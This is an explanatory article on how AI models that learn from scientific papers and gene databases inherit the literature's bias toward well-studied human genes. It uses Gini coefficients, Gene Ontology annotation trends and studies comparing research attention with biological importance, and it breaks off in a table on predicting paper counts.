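# How AI models trained on scientific literature inherit its bias toward well-studied genes

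## Genes, annotations and the models that learn from papers

Biologists have written more than a thousand papers on some human genes and almost none on others. AI systems now learn from those papers and from the databases that curators compile from them, and scientists use the systems to diagnose patients, rank drug targets and choose experiments. These systems can rank a gene highly because it matters to the disease in question or because so many people have written about it, and users cannot tell which from the output alone.

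*Automating candidate gene prioritization with large language models* (Khan, Toufiq and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a short list of genes worth measuring or targeting in sepsis, the runaway response to infection that damages a patient's own organs. The team started with 10,824 genes from a catalogue of gene activity in human blood. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, scored each gene from 0 to 10 on eight criteria, such as its part in causing the disease and its promise as a drug target, which cut the list to 609. The team then searched a library of sepsis papers for passages that backed the scores, and more rounds of scoring and clustering cut the list to 30. Of those, 19 were already in the team's reference set of sepsis genes. The 30 included IL10, TREM1, S100A9 and NLRP3, which a sepsis researcher could probably have named without help.

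These genes may really be central to sepsis, since people had reasons to study them, and a perfect model would name them too. But GPT-4o also learned from text that mentions some genes constantly and most genes hardly at all, so a high score may partly reflect how much text there was about a gene. The library search also favors well-studied genes. It can retrieve nothing about a gene that no sepsis paper mentions, and the team had stocked the library with full papers that other scientists cite heavily. On the scoring scale, 0 stood for "no evidence" and 9 or 10 for "strong evidence", so a gene that nobody has examined in sepsis should get a zero even if it drives the disease. The scale is a sensible guard against a model that invents things, but it also ties a gene's score to how much attention researchers have given it.

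Attention here means how much researchers study a gene, usually measured by the number of papers that mention it. It is unrelated to the attention mechanism in neural networks.

We can't tell from one list of 30 genes which explanation is right, and the questions it raises are general. How uneven is research attention across human genes, and does biology justify the unevenness? When a model favours well-studied genes more than the right answers warrant, is it only inheriting the imbalance in its training material or also amplifying it, and how could we measure the difference? Do language models, networks of linked facts and systems that pick experiments all have the same bias? Can anyone correct it without discarding what the literature gets right? In the meantime, how much should scientists rely on a model's choice of gene?

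### Genes, and the experiments that test nearly all of them

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA. In a protein-coding gene, the RNA carries the instructions for making a protein, and proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. Humans have around 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to *Human genes* (Dunham, 2018). Humans also have just under 16,000 genes that produce RNA but no protein, though that count is much less settled. Research on how unevenly genes are studied mostly concerns the protein-coding ones.

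Biologists used to pick a gene and then work on it for years. Dunham recalls that before the genome era, sequencing a single gene could fill a doctoral thesis. Genome-wide experiments instead cover nearly every gene, and the researcher finds out afterwards which ones responded. A gene that passes the experiment's threshold for an effect is called a "hit".

Gene expression studies measure how much RNA a cell or tissue makes from each gene. A team might compare skin from patients with skin from healthy people, and the hits are the genes whose RNA levels differ. Genetic association studies compare the DNA of many people with and without a disease to find small sequence differences that are more common in one group. Their hits are places in the genome that can each hold many genes, so researchers still have to work out which gene is responsible.

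In a CRISPR screen, researchers intervene on genes directly, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch off or activate thousands of them, one per cell. They then see which cells changed in the trait they are studying. The screens in *AssayBench* (2026), a collection for testing language models, cover 13,826 genes on average. The hits, meaning the genes that affect the trait, can be few. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) describes a genome-wide screen for genes that regulate NF-κB, a protein complex that turns on inflammation, in which 169 genes were true hits.

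Even a short list of hits is usually too long to follow up in full, so researchers can use a model to choose among them. *Surprising drug targets for psoriasis emerge from comprehensive CRISPR study*, published by the research organisation Biohub in July 2026, describes a project that screened human skin cells for new ways to treat psoriasis. The screen identified hundreds of genes, according to Northwestern University's *AI-Guided Study Uncovers Drug Targets for Psoriasis*, and the team sorted them with an AI tool called VirtualCRISPR. Technology Networks reported that the team asked the model whether existing research would have predicted each hit, and gave priority to strong hits that had been overlooked in the literature. One was OXTR, which encodes the oxytocin receptor and had no established link to psoriasis. The psoriasis team drew on the same kind of knowledge as the sepsis team,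 but treated a lack of published evidence for a gene as a reason to look closer, whereas the sepsis team had favoured genes with such evidence.

Genome-wide experiments test genes largely regardless of how well studied they are. Dunham argues that if researchers followed up whichever genes these experiments identified, knowledge of gene function should by now have spread across the full range of human genes. The experiments also provide a way to check a model, because the genes it ranks highest can be compared with the genes that responded. Experimental results are much closer to neutral than paper counts, but not perfectly so. For instance, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) note in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* that longer genes have more association-study results.

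### From experiment to annotation

Researchers make many choices between getting a list of hits and publishing their results. *LocusPackRat* (2026), which introduces a software package for sorting candidates from association studies, describes some of these choices. In its worked example, the team kept only genes that had a clear human counterpart, were active in the cell type they planned to use, and coded for a protein, since protein-coding genes have historically been easier to manipulate. That left 950 genes. As a last filter, lab members went through these by hand, using their own expertise and "an eye for biological plausibility". Plausibility depends on what people already know about a gene, so this is one step where a bias toward familiar genes can enter unintentionally.

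Researchers narrow the set of genes further when they write up their results. Richardson and colleagues gathered 15 papers that reported genome-wide CRISPR screens. Together, the screens found 9,268 genes whose loss changed something measurable, but the papers' titles and abstracts named only 18. An abstract can't list thousands of genes, so some narrowing is unavoidable, but it matters which genes are chosen. The rest are still available in the hit lists that researchers upload to public repositories, but a model trained on abstracts learns about only the 18 from these papers.

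Specialists called curators then read the papers and enter their findings into databases. One kind of entry, an annotation, records something known about a gene, such as its function or a disease it contributes to. The standard vocabulary for function is the Gene Ontology (GO), which has 39,906 terms according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025). Each term describes what a protein does at the molecular level ("molecular function"), where in the cell it works ("cellular component"), or the larger job it contributes to ("biological process"). The terms nest, so that "DNA-binding transcription factor activity" is a kind of "transcription regulator activity". Each GO annotation links one gene product to one term, so a well-understood gene usually needs many annotations.

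By July 2025, the Gene Ontology held 1,135,364 experimentally supported annotations across all species, drawn from more than 185,000 papers. In the preceding three years, curators had added new annotations from roughly 15,000 papers, including older ones that no one had curated before.

Each annotation rests on stated evidence, and the type of evidence matters a good deal for obscure genes. Experiments alone provide annotations for 68% of human protein-coding genes. Aleksander and colleagues describe how curators extend this coverage by arranging related genes from 144 species in family trees, working out where on the tree a function probably arose, and assigning it to the descendants. This raises coverage to 84%, although only 47% of the genes have annotations of all three kinds. The method helps most when a gene has well-studied relatives, and it cannot assign a function if nobody has done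 an experiment on any member of the family.

A blank in the database may therefore mean that a gene lacks a function or that nobody has looked for it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *When gene summaries reveal the answers* that tests which treat every blank as a "no" can mark a correct prediction wrong. Study bias is the usual name for a pattern in the records that comes from what researchers chose to examine rather than from biology.

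### How the literature gets into a model

Many biological AI models don't learn from prose. *Large Language Models Meet Virtual Cell* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) surveys models trained on DNA and protein sequences, and others, such as Geneformer, trained on measurements of gene activity in tens of millions of cells. Several newer systems pair cell data with scientific text. Models that do learn from the literature take it in by three main routes.

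The simplest way for a model to inherit this bias is through its training text. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which for large general models includes scientific papers. Each passage that mentions a gene is a chance to adjust the model's internal numbers, so a gene with ten thousand mentions has far more influence on them than a gene with three. The result is what statisticians call a prior, an expectation the model has before it sees any data from the experiment at hand. Many biologists want models to supply such a prior. In a 2025 lecture, *Language-guided biology*, James Zou of Stanford University proposed using what language models have learned as a general prior for biology.

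Software can also supply text to a language model after training by looking up relevant papers and adding them to the question, as in the sepsis project's second stage. Li and colleagues describe one such system, BioRAG, which indexes more than 22 million articles. Annotations can also shape training. Aleksander and colleagues cite rBio, a model from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, whose developers used GO to reward answers that agreed with established facts. A true answer about a gene with no annotations would presumably receive little reward.

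A less obvious route turns written descriptions of genes into numbers. The standard example is GenePT, which Chen and Zou (2024) introduced in *Simple and effective embedding model for single-cell biology built from ChatGPT*. GenePT passes a short text about each gene through a language model, which outputs an "embedding", a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Zou illustrates this with a text on the gene CD24, which mentions two diseases, some pathways, and the GO annotations "protein kinase binding" and "carbohydrate binding".

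*LitGene* (2026) describes the calculation for a related model. Software splits the summary into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model gives each token a list of 768 numbers that depends on the words around it, and the average of these lists represents the gene. Statistical methods can then use that average to group genes or predict their functions. *Mapping Gene Expression to an Interpretable Semantic Space* (2026) explains that GenePT also represents a whole cell as an average over its genes, weighted by how active each gene is in that cell. What people have written about genes can therefore influence the analysis of new measurements that contain no text.

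GenePT uses the gene summaries in NCBI Gene, a US government database. Curators wrote many of them, but for genes without a curator's summary the database shows sentences that the Alliance of Genome Resources, a consortium of biological databases, generates automatically from GO annotations. Wu and colleagues counted such summaries for 6,172 of 19,256 human protein-coding genes in October 2026. The share was 58% among genes with one to ten linked papers and 6% among those with 101 to 1,000. Information about a little-studied gene therefore often passes from an experiment to a paper, then to a GO annotation, then to a generated sentence, which GenePT converts into numbers. The text behind GenePT's 2024 release kept the generated sentences but dropped the tags that identified their source. Checking the numbers against GO is then a problematic test, because the input already contained some of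 the GO annotations.

The remaining route is the knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are genes, drugs and diseases and whose links are recorded relationships between them. Many links come from curated databases. GEARS, a model that predicts how a cell responds when researchers alter a gene, relies on such links. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025) describes GEARS as using shared GO annotations to extrapolate from genes in its training data to genes outside it. A gene with no annotations would have no neighbours from which GEARS could extrapolate.

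Other links come directly from papers. Software first has to find the gene names, and *Literature-informed gene extraction and ranking for multimodal data fusion* (2026) confirmed that machine learning does this better than dictionaries or hand-written rules. Language models can now also extract the relationships. *Integrating 730,947 exome sequences with clinical literature improves gene discovery* (2026) used language-model agents to read PubMed abstracts and collected 47,839 links between genes and diseases. Of these, 1,961 were strong associations missing from GenCC, a curated database of such links. Text mining can fill gaps that curators leave, but only where someone has published on the genes involved.

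Several of a single model's inputs may reflect how much a gene has been studied. *Genetic evidence informs the direction of therapeutic modulation in drug development* (2025) describes drug discovery models that use 425 numbers per gene. Of these, 256 come from GenePT, and others record the gene's role in inherited diseases, as catalogued by curators. Another is the number of research antibodies that exist for the gene's protein, which probably tracks how many laboratories have wanted to study that protein.

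## How unevenly human genes are studied

The number of papers on a human gene ranges from almost none to tens of thousands. *Landscape of Gene Essentiality in Cancer Cell Death Pathways*, published in April 2026, reports paper counts for its candidate cancer genes from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. MTOR had 35,899 papers and KRAS had 23,329. Twenty-five candidates had fewer than 100 each, including H2AC16, which had two.

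Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, ranked human genes by number of PubMed papers. Most had tens to low hundreds, while a small group had thousands and a few had more than ten thousand. They warn that these counts combine discovery studies, reviews, clinical reports and papers that only use a familiar gene as a reference marker. Some of the papers counted for TP53, the tumour suppressor gene at or near the top of most rankings, probably use it only as a marker.

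Attention is just as concentrated when measured by share of the literature. For *Darkness in the Human Gene and Protein Function Space* (2018), Sinha, Eisenhaber and colleagues searched papers and patents published up to the end of 2017 for the names of genes and proteins. They found 17,824 proteins mentioned at least once. The top 9% of these accounted for 78% of the literature, and ten proteins, including insulin and albumin, accounted for about a tenth. The least-mentioned 37% accounted for roughly 0.5%, and thousands more proteins were never mentioned. The Cancer Researcher's *The most popular genes in the human genome* (2017) summarised an earlier tally from a feature in Nature, in which 100 genes accounted for a quarter of the papers covered.

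### The Gini coefficient

Shares like these depend on where one draws the line, at 100 genes or at 9%. To compare databases or years, researchers usually reduce the whole distribution to one number, the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when every gene has the same count and close to 1 when a single gene has everything. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, calculate it as

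G = (Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

where n is the number of genes and xᵢ is the count for gene i. The top line adds up the gaps between every gene and every other gene, and the bottom line scales the result by the number of genes and the total count.

For example, five imaginary genes might have 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80 papers. The differences between the ten possible pairs (1, 3, 8, 78, 2, 7, 77, 5, 75 and 70) add up to 326. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 652. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 100, or 1,000, which gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. The coefficient would be 0 if each gene had 20 papers and 0.8, the maximum for five genes, if one gene had all 100. For 20,000 genes, the maximum is almost exactly 1.

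If the paper count for each of the five genes doubles, the Gini coefficient stays at 0.65, because it depends only on each gene's share of the total. Adding a sixth gene with no papers raises it to 0.71, even though the other five counts are unchanged. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies of gene inequality comes from whether they include genes with no papers.

Struck, Mannakee and Gutenkunst (2018), in *The impact of genome-wide association studies on biomedical research publications*, used 553,184 publications that curators had linked to human genes. The Gini coefficient, which here measures how unevenly papers are spread across genes, was 0.65 for papers from before 2005 and 0.73 for papers from 2005 onwards. They split the record at 2005 because the catalogue of genetic association studies starts then, and such studies could have spread attention to new genes. For comparison,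 they cite 0.48 for household income in the United States and 0.625 for household income worldwide. The figure for papers on yeast genes was only 0.43, so such an uneven distribution isn't inevitable, though yeast has far fewer genes and is much easier to experiment on.

### Interest, annotations and information

A gene can have many papers and few recorded functions, or the reverse. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates interest in a protein (how much people write about it) from knowledge (what is recorded about its function in the Gene Ontology), and tracks both from 2013 to 2022. The study counts proteins rather than genes, but the two correspond closely enough for the results to be comparable.

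They measured interest with the fractional counts that Sinha and colleagues had applied to the literature. Each paper is worth one point, divided among the proteins it names in proportion to how often it names each one. If a paper mentions one protein nine times and another once, the first gets 0.9 and the second 0.1. A protein's total across all papers is its number of "full publication equivalents". A protein that appears once in a long list therefore gets less credit than the protein the paper is about. The method relies on software to recognise names, and Sinha and colleagues caution that the errors make the data unsuitable for judging any single gene. Struck and colleagues preferred links made by curators because software can pick up genes that a paper mentions only in passing.

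The number of annotations a protein has can be a badly misleading measure of how much is known about it. Huntingtin, the protein behind Huntington's disease, had 1,052 experimental annotations for molecular function by the end of 2022, more than any other human protein. About 900 came from large-scale experiments, and most of those were the same term, "protein binding", repeated for different binding partners. Nearly every protein binds to some other protein, so the term reveals very little about what huntingtin does. The Gene Ontology Consortium excludes direct "protein binding" annotations from its total of experimental annotations in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*.

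Counting each distinct term once removes the repetition, but "protein binding" still counts as much as a precise description of an enzyme. Phan and colleagues therefore also measured information content, which gives more weight to rarer terms. Gene Ontology terms are nested, so they calculated P, the share of proteins with a term's broader parent terms that also have the term itself. The term adds log₂(1/P) bits. If half of those proteins have the term, it adds 1 bit, and if only 1 in 1,024 has it, it adds 10. A protein's information content is the sum over all its terms and their parents, each counted once.

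By this measure, "protein binding" is worth 0.15 bits, because about 90% of annotated proteins carry that label. For 36% of proteins with a molecular-function annotation, it is the only one. DHX9, an enzyme that unwinds DNA and RNA, has 184.5 bits. Huntingtin's roughly 900 annotations from large-scale experiments add up to 5 bits.

Information content is a better measure than counting "protein binding" hundreds of times, but it calculates a term's rarity from the same uneven database. A term may be rare because few proteins have that function or because few laboratories have tested for it, and the formula gives an equally high score in both cases.

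Even a good measure of the database can miss what biologists know. Feuermann, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling*, give the example of ATG7. Experiments on the human protein had added only one molecular activity to the database, which was that it pairs with copies of itself. Experiments on the mouse and yeast versions had shown something much more useful, that it activates two particular small proteins. A count restricted to experiments on human proteins therefore makes it look as if almost nothing is known about what ATG7 does.

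Research interest in a protein is only loosely related to how much is known about it. At the end of 2022, the rank correlation between a protein's publication equivalents and its information content was 0.42 for molecular function, 0.34 for biological process and 0.17 for location in the cell. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put everything in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Interest in 2013 was almost unrelated to how much functional information a protein gained over the next nine years, with correlations of 0.11 for molecular function and 0.05 for biological process.

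One reason is that many papers mention a protein without studying it. Doctors routinely measure albumin, C-reactive protein, insulin and interleukin-6 in patients, and the resulting reports add nothing to the record of what these proteins do. Phan and colleagues removed 109 such markers, plus CD4 and TNF, before calculating the correlations for 2022, and the correlations were still weak. Curators also add annotations long after publication. Half of the experimental annotations arrived at least four years after the paper they came from, and a quarter took ten years or more. Some functions also don't need many papers to establish. Sinha and colleagues describe PIG-K, part of the machinery that attaches fatty anchors to proteins. Researchers discovered the protein, its location in the cell and its function there in five papers over less than three years.

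A language model trained on papers and a model trained on the Gene Ontology therefore learn from data with different biases. Albumin, for example, appears very often in papers, but its functional record in the Gene Ontology stopped growing some time ago.

### Has annotation become more unequal?

Haynes and colleagues found that annotations became more unevenly distributed across human genes between 2001 and 2017. Over that period, the Gene Ontology grew from 32,259 annotations for 9,664 human genes to 185,276 annotations for 17,314 genes, and the Gini coefficient rose from 0.25 to 0.47. Seven other measures of inequality also rose, all by more than the Gini coefficient did. The researchers also looked at 12 other organisms. Inequality rose in mouse and rat much as it had in humans, but it fell in some of the others.

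They then calculated the coefficient for other databases, using versions from 2016 and 2017:

| Database | What they counted for each gene | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reactome | Biological pathways that include it | 0.33 |
| Comparative Toxicogenomics Database | Biological pathways that include it | 0.47 |
| Comparative Toxicogenomics Database | Chemicals linked to it | 0.63 |
| Protein Data Bank | 3D structures of its protein | 0.68 |
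| DrugBank | Drugs that act on it | 0.70 |
| GeneRIF | Short notes on its function, each tied to a paper | 0.79 |
| PubPular | Papers linking it to a disease | 0.82 |

GeneRIF and PubPular, the two resources that follow individual papers most closely, are the most uneven. Some of the unevenness across these resources must reflect real biology, though. Some proteins are much easier to target with drugs than others, so DrugBank would be uneven even if researchers had tested every protein equally.

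Haynes and colleagues simulated the growth of the Gene Ontology to find out what could have produced its rise in inequality. They started from the first release in 2001 and, for each later release, distributed the real number of new annotations among the genes according to one of seven rules. One rule gave every gene an equal number. Another gave each gene a number proportional to its share of annotations in 2001, and a third shuffled those shares among the genes at every release, so that the favoured genes kept changing. The other four used the square, the cube or an exponential of a gene's share, in most cases to give even more of the new annotations to the genes that were already ahead.

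The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, started at 0.25. It would have stayed there under proportional growth, or fallen to roughly 0.04 if all the growth had been shared equally among the original genes. Instead, it nearly doubled. Haynes and colleagues report that the rules with increasingly biased growth came closest to matching this increase, a pattern they describe as the rich getting richer.

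In the simulation, a gene with no annotations in 2001 can never receive any under the proportional rule or the rules that square or cube the shares, because its share is zero. But some 7,650 genes entered the database by 2017. New genes usually start with one or two annotations, so adding many of them widens the spread among annotated genes even if curators don't favour any genes. This may partly explain why the biased rules fit better.

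Phan and colleagues found high inequality from 2013 to 2022 but no general rise. Their inequality coefficients for the Gene Ontology lay between 0.4 and 0.65, depending on the type of function and on whether they measured annotations, distinct terms or information, and most changed little over the period. The information in molecular-function annotations was among the most unequal, at about 0.6, largely because many proteins' only such annotation was "protein binding".

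The two studies don't really conflict. Phan and colleagues point out that, for the years both studies cover, the earlier team's figures for experimental annotations were also around 0.5, so most of the rise had happened before the period they studied. The teams also counted different things. Haynes and colleagues excluded annotations that software had assigned without review but kept some based on a curator's judgement or an author's statement, and they combined molecular functions with biological processes. Phan and colleagues accepted only experimental evidence and analysed each type of function separately.

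Both teams left out genes with no annotations, and this matters more than the other differences in determining whether inequality has risen. Of the 20,698 protein-coding genes on the list Haynes and colleagues used, about 11,000 had no annotation that counted in 2001, and about 3,400 still had none in 2017. If we include those genes as zeros, we estimate from the published figures that inequality fell, from a Gini coefficient of roughly 0.65 in 2001 to 0.56 in 2017. The gap among annotated genes widened while thousands of other genes received their first annotations, so a study can report either trend depending on which genes it includes. The estimate that includes the zeros seems more relevant to an AI model that has to rank any gene in the genome.

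Phan and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they also followed a fixed group, the 7,831 proteins that already had experimental annotations by 2013, so newly annotated proteins could not affect the result. In this group, the Gini coefficient for molecular-function information fell from 0.59 to 0.51 by 2022, and nearly half of the proteins that started with only "protein binding" gained a more informative annotation. Across all annotated proteins, the coefficient did not fall, because 6,800 proteins received their first molecular-function annotation in those years, 43% of them only from large experiments that provide little information about each protein.

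Deliberate effort can quickly expand what is recorded about a gene. Information on the molecular function of PARK7, a gene linked to Parkinson's disease, grew sixfold between 2013 and 2014, and Phan and colleagues think a British Parkinson's initiative that began in January 2014 was the likely cause.

Curators can also make the record more even by changing what they keep. According to the supplement to *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling*, the most annotated 10% of genes account for 37% of the raw experimental annotations. In the set that its curators built by reviewing families of related genes, the top 10% account for 15%. The curators attribute most of the original skew to bias in the literature rather than to some genes having more functions. They may well be right, but the comparison can't prove it, because they chose a short list of independent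 functions for each gene, which would shrink the largest entries whether or not the literature was biased.

### Do the same genes stay ahead?

Papers are distributed more unequally than annotations. Phan and colleagues put the Gini coefficient for publication equivalents at 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022. The coefficient for molecular-function information is about 0.6, but part of the gap arises because the paper data include many proteins with no experimental annotation. Adding those proteins to the annotation data as zeros would raise that coefficient to a little over 0.7, so papers would still be more concentrated.

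The small decline in the Gini coefficient, from 0.87 to 0.85, seems to be real. The median protein went from 13.7 publication equivalents to 34.2, a 2.5-fold increase, while the mean rose 1.9-fold, from 143.1 to 277.1. The typical protein therefore gained slightly on the mean in relative terms but fell much further behind it in absolute terms. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018) fits papers per gene with a log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the counts form a bell shape. For such a curve, the ratio of mean to median determines the Gini coefficient, and the ratios from Phan and colleagues give 0.87 and 0.85, the same values they measured directly.

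This decline is compatible with the rise that Struck and colleagues found. They compared papers published before and after 2005, whereas Phan and colleagues used running totals, which include all earlier papers and so change slowly. Together, the two studies suggest that attention became more concentrated after 2005 and that the accumulated literature has since stayed about as lopsided as it was. Eswaran and colleagues show the same long tail in their 2026 counts but don't calculate a Gini coefficient, so the 2022 figure is probably the most recent one available for the whole genome.

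Phan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between a protein's publication equivalents in 2013 and the number it gained by 2022. Ranking proteins by their past papers would therefore have closely predicted which ones gained the most. This correlation does not prove that the gap between well-studied and little-studied proteins is widening.

The five imaginary genes described earlier have 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80 papers. If each doubles its total, the gains are in the same order as the starting counts, so the rank correlation is 1, and the Gini coefficient stays at 0.65. If they instead gain 6, 7, 9, 15 and 63 papers, the rank correlation is still 1, but the Gini coefficient drops to 0.57. A high rank correlation therefore shows that the most-studied genes keep gaining the most papers, but not whether they gain more or less than their existing share. The drop in the Gini coefficient from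 0.87 to 0.85 suggests that they gained slightly less in this decade.

The 0.94 figure is evidence that the same genes tend to stay well studied. Richardson and colleagues likewise found that present-day papers mainly feature genes that already had many publications before the Human Genome Project finished in 2003. The most-studied genes have still changed over time. The Cancer Researcher notes that haemoglobin genes drew much of the attention before the 1980s and that attention to CD4 surged in the late 1980s and 1990s.

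Unlike with papers, proteins that had more functional information in 2013 tended to gain less of it by 2022, with rank correlations of −0.24 for molecular function and −0.41 for biological process. Phan and colleagues suspect saturation, because the Gene Ontology eventually runs out of terms for new findings. They cite GLRX3, whose molecular-function record hasn't changed since 2017, even though research on it has continued, because no term exists for the newer findings.

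Progress on the least-studied proteins may have slowed. Sinha and colleagues counted how many proteins each year appeared in the literature for the first time or passed a given number of publication equivalents. Those numbers grew until 2000 and then declined, even though annual output in the life sciences doubled between 2000 and 2017. Some decline was inevitable, since a protein can be mentioned for the first time only once. But thousands had still not been mentioned by 2017, and the fastest-growing group in the literature was proteins that already had at least 500 publication equivalents each.

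## Whether research attention follows biological importance

A researcher who spends a career on TP53 may simply have chosen an important gene. If a few genes mattered far more to human biology than the rest, they would deserve most of the papers. The inequality figures in the previous section therefore don't show bias on their own. The skew is a bias only if biological importance varies much less from gene to gene than paper counts do, and if the difference comes from history and convenience rather than from good scientific reasons that the measures of importance miss.

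There are good reasons to study some genes more than others. Phan and colleagues point out that studying every gene equally would be inefficient and practically infeasible, and that researchers may sensibly start with disease genes, highly conserved genes or members of key biochemical pathways. How closely research attention follows such reasons needs to be tested.

### How much more important are the well-studied genes?

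There is no single measure of a gene's importance. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, a 2018 study led by Thomas Stoeger of Northwestern University, used two substitutes. The first was intolerance to loss of function. Most people carry a few broken genes, but some genes are almost never found broken in large collections of human DNA, presumably because people with a broken copy were less likely to survive or have children. The second was a link to a trait in genetic association studies. The most-studied genes were around three to five times as likely as the least-studied to meet these criteria.

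In September 2018 Stoeger told Lindemann, in *Most of the Human Genome Isn't Being Actively Studied*, that the most-studied 10% of genes are around four times as important for human physiology as the least-studied 10%, but that researchers study them around 2,000 times as much. The 2,000 figure doesn't appear in the text of the paper, which gives a "13-fold" difference in attention. That may be a slip for 13 doublings, a factor of about 8,000, because the methods section describes a scale on which each step is a doubling. The 2,000 figure is plausible because, if papers per gene follow a log-normal curve with the Gini coefficients that Phan and colleagues measured, the most-studied tenth of genes gets between 1,700 and 2,600 times as many papers as the least-studied tenth.

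Even so, the fourfold difference in importance can't be fairly compared with the 2,000-fold difference in attention, because the importance measures are yes-or-no traits. If 15% of the least-studied genes are intolerant to loss of function, the trait could be only about seven times as common among the most-studied genes, even if all of them had it. The comparison is good evidence that many important genes get little study, but it doesn't measure how disproportionate the attention is.

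Researchers have deleted yeast's roughly 6,000 genes one at a time and recorded how much each loss harms the cells, which provides a graded measure of each gene's importance. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, compared that harm with the year in which each gene first appeared in the published record of which proteins bind to which. More important genes tended to appear earlier, but the correlation was only −0.28, so importance accounts for about 8% of the variation in when genes first appeared. Researchers also kept returning to familiar genes. By 1995 the record covered 390 genes, compared with about 655 in simulations that shuffled the order of the discoveries.

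Research on human genes shows the same mild preference for important ones. Stoeger and Amaral (2022), in *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes*, looked up when a paper first named each gene in its title or abstract. By 2018, no paper had done so for 14% of protein-coding genes, but the figure was only 2.2% among the genes under the strongest evolutionary pressure, which seem the most vital. A single mention does not mean a gene has been studied much, however, and since the late 1990s newly named genes have received less than their share of papers, even after allowing for importance.

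Some neglected genes are essential. In *Functional unknomics*, Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023) reduced the activity of 260 genes in fruit flies, one at a time, choosing genes that flies and humans share but that biologists knew almost nothing about. For 62 of them (24%), all or nearly all of the flies failed to develop normally past the pupal stage. The rate is probably lower among obscure genes in general, because the team picked genes that most animals share. But geneticists had missed these 62 despite screening fruit flies for essential genes for decades.

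### Papers compared with disease evidence

A gene that matters little to most cells can matter a great deal in one disease, so Haynes and colleagues compared research attention with biological evidence disease by disease. They pooled 619 gene expression studies, covering 104 conditions and more than 41,000 patients, and ranked genes in each condition by how reliably their activity differed between patients and controls. Among gene–disease pairs with at least ten papers, the number of papers had almost no correlation with the strength of the expression evidence (rank correlation −0.003). Only 19.5% of the published pairs showed a reliable difference in expression. The number of papers also had almost no correlation with evidence from genetic association studies (0.017).

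Paper counts rose with the number of Gene Ontology annotations a gene had, with a correlation of 0.110. Haynes and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on well-annotated genes at the expense of those with the strongest molecular evidence. The correlation's p-value is tiny, but the reported values imply a sample of roughly 5,500 gene–disease pairs, and in a sample that large even a weak correlation can have a tiny p-value. Annotation counts account for only about 1% of the variation in paper ranks (0.110 squared is 0.012). If you picked two gene–disease pairs at random and guessed that the one with the better-annotated gene had more papers, you would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This test therefore gives little support to the claim that researchers choose genes by their annotations.

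Both results probably understate the real relationships. Dropping every pair with fewer than ten papers removes the most interesting contrast, between genes that people study in a disease and genes they don't, and narrowing a variable's range usually pushes a correlation towards zero. Expression is also a rough guide to cause, because illness changes the activity of many genes, and some genes cause illness without any change in activity. Haynes and colleagues mention BRCA1 in breast cancer, where the disease often starts with an inherited mutation, and CD4, the protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Neither gene necessarily stands out in expression data, but few people would call the attention they get misplaced.

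In *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer*, Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020) also found no consistent relationship between the number of papers on a gene and clinical severity in glioma, colon cancer and prostate cancer. Nor did paper counts consistently track how central a gene was in a network of genes whose activity rises and falls together. The clinical data have a similar weakness, as they warn that a strong statistical association with a patient's outcome need not mean a large effect. For Alzheimer's disease, Richardson and colleagues report that 44% of the genes that a US government programme had identified as promising targets had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease.

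Haynes and colleagues give PTK7 as an example of what researchers can gain by following the data. They had linked the gene to non-small cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer, when its protein was still labelled an "orphan". In what they call a very short span, the finding led to a drug, an antibody that binds to PTK7 on tumour cells and delivers a toxin to them. The drug had completed its first safety trial by the time they wrote in 2018.

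The drug has not become a treatment. In that trial, tumours responded in 27% of 63 ovarian cancer patients and 19% of 31 lung cancer patients, according to *A review of recent advances on single use of antibody-drug conjugates*. A later trial enrolled 65 lung cancer patients whose tumours made PTK7. *Engineering the Future of ADCs in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* reports a response rate of 18% and a median time of 5.5 months before the disease progressed or the patient died. Development ended in August 2023, according to *Innovative use of therapeutic antibodies in lung cancer*. A review of the *PTK7* gene says weak responses in some types of lung tumour may have been the reason, and gives a response rate of 30% in the most responsive type. Other groups are working on new PTK7 drugs, including MTX-13, which carries a different toxin.

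PTK7 is still a reasonable target, but it is not yet an example of a neglected gene that led to an approved drug. The setback is weak evidence against choosing genes from expression data, because most experimental cancer drugs fail, including those that target well-studied genes.

### History and convenience

Something other than importance must explain most of the differences in how much attention genes receive. Stoeger's 2018 team tried to predict how many papers each gene had without using anything that people had written about it. They collected 430 features for each of 12,948 genes, such as the gene's length, the electrical charge of its protein and the amount of its RNA in the liver. All the features came from the gene's sequence or from genome-wide experiments. The team used gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds together many small decision trees, each of which corrects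 errors left by the earlier ones. They trained the model on 90% of the genes, predicted paper counts for the other 10%, and repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits. They then added historical information to the model's inputs.

| What the model knew about each gene | Rank correlation between predicted and actual paper counts |
|---|---|
| The 15 most useful features | 0.61 |
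| All 430 features | 0.64 |
| All 430, plus the year of the first paper on the gene | 0.75 |
| All 430, plus the years of the first papers on related genes in other species | 0.81 |
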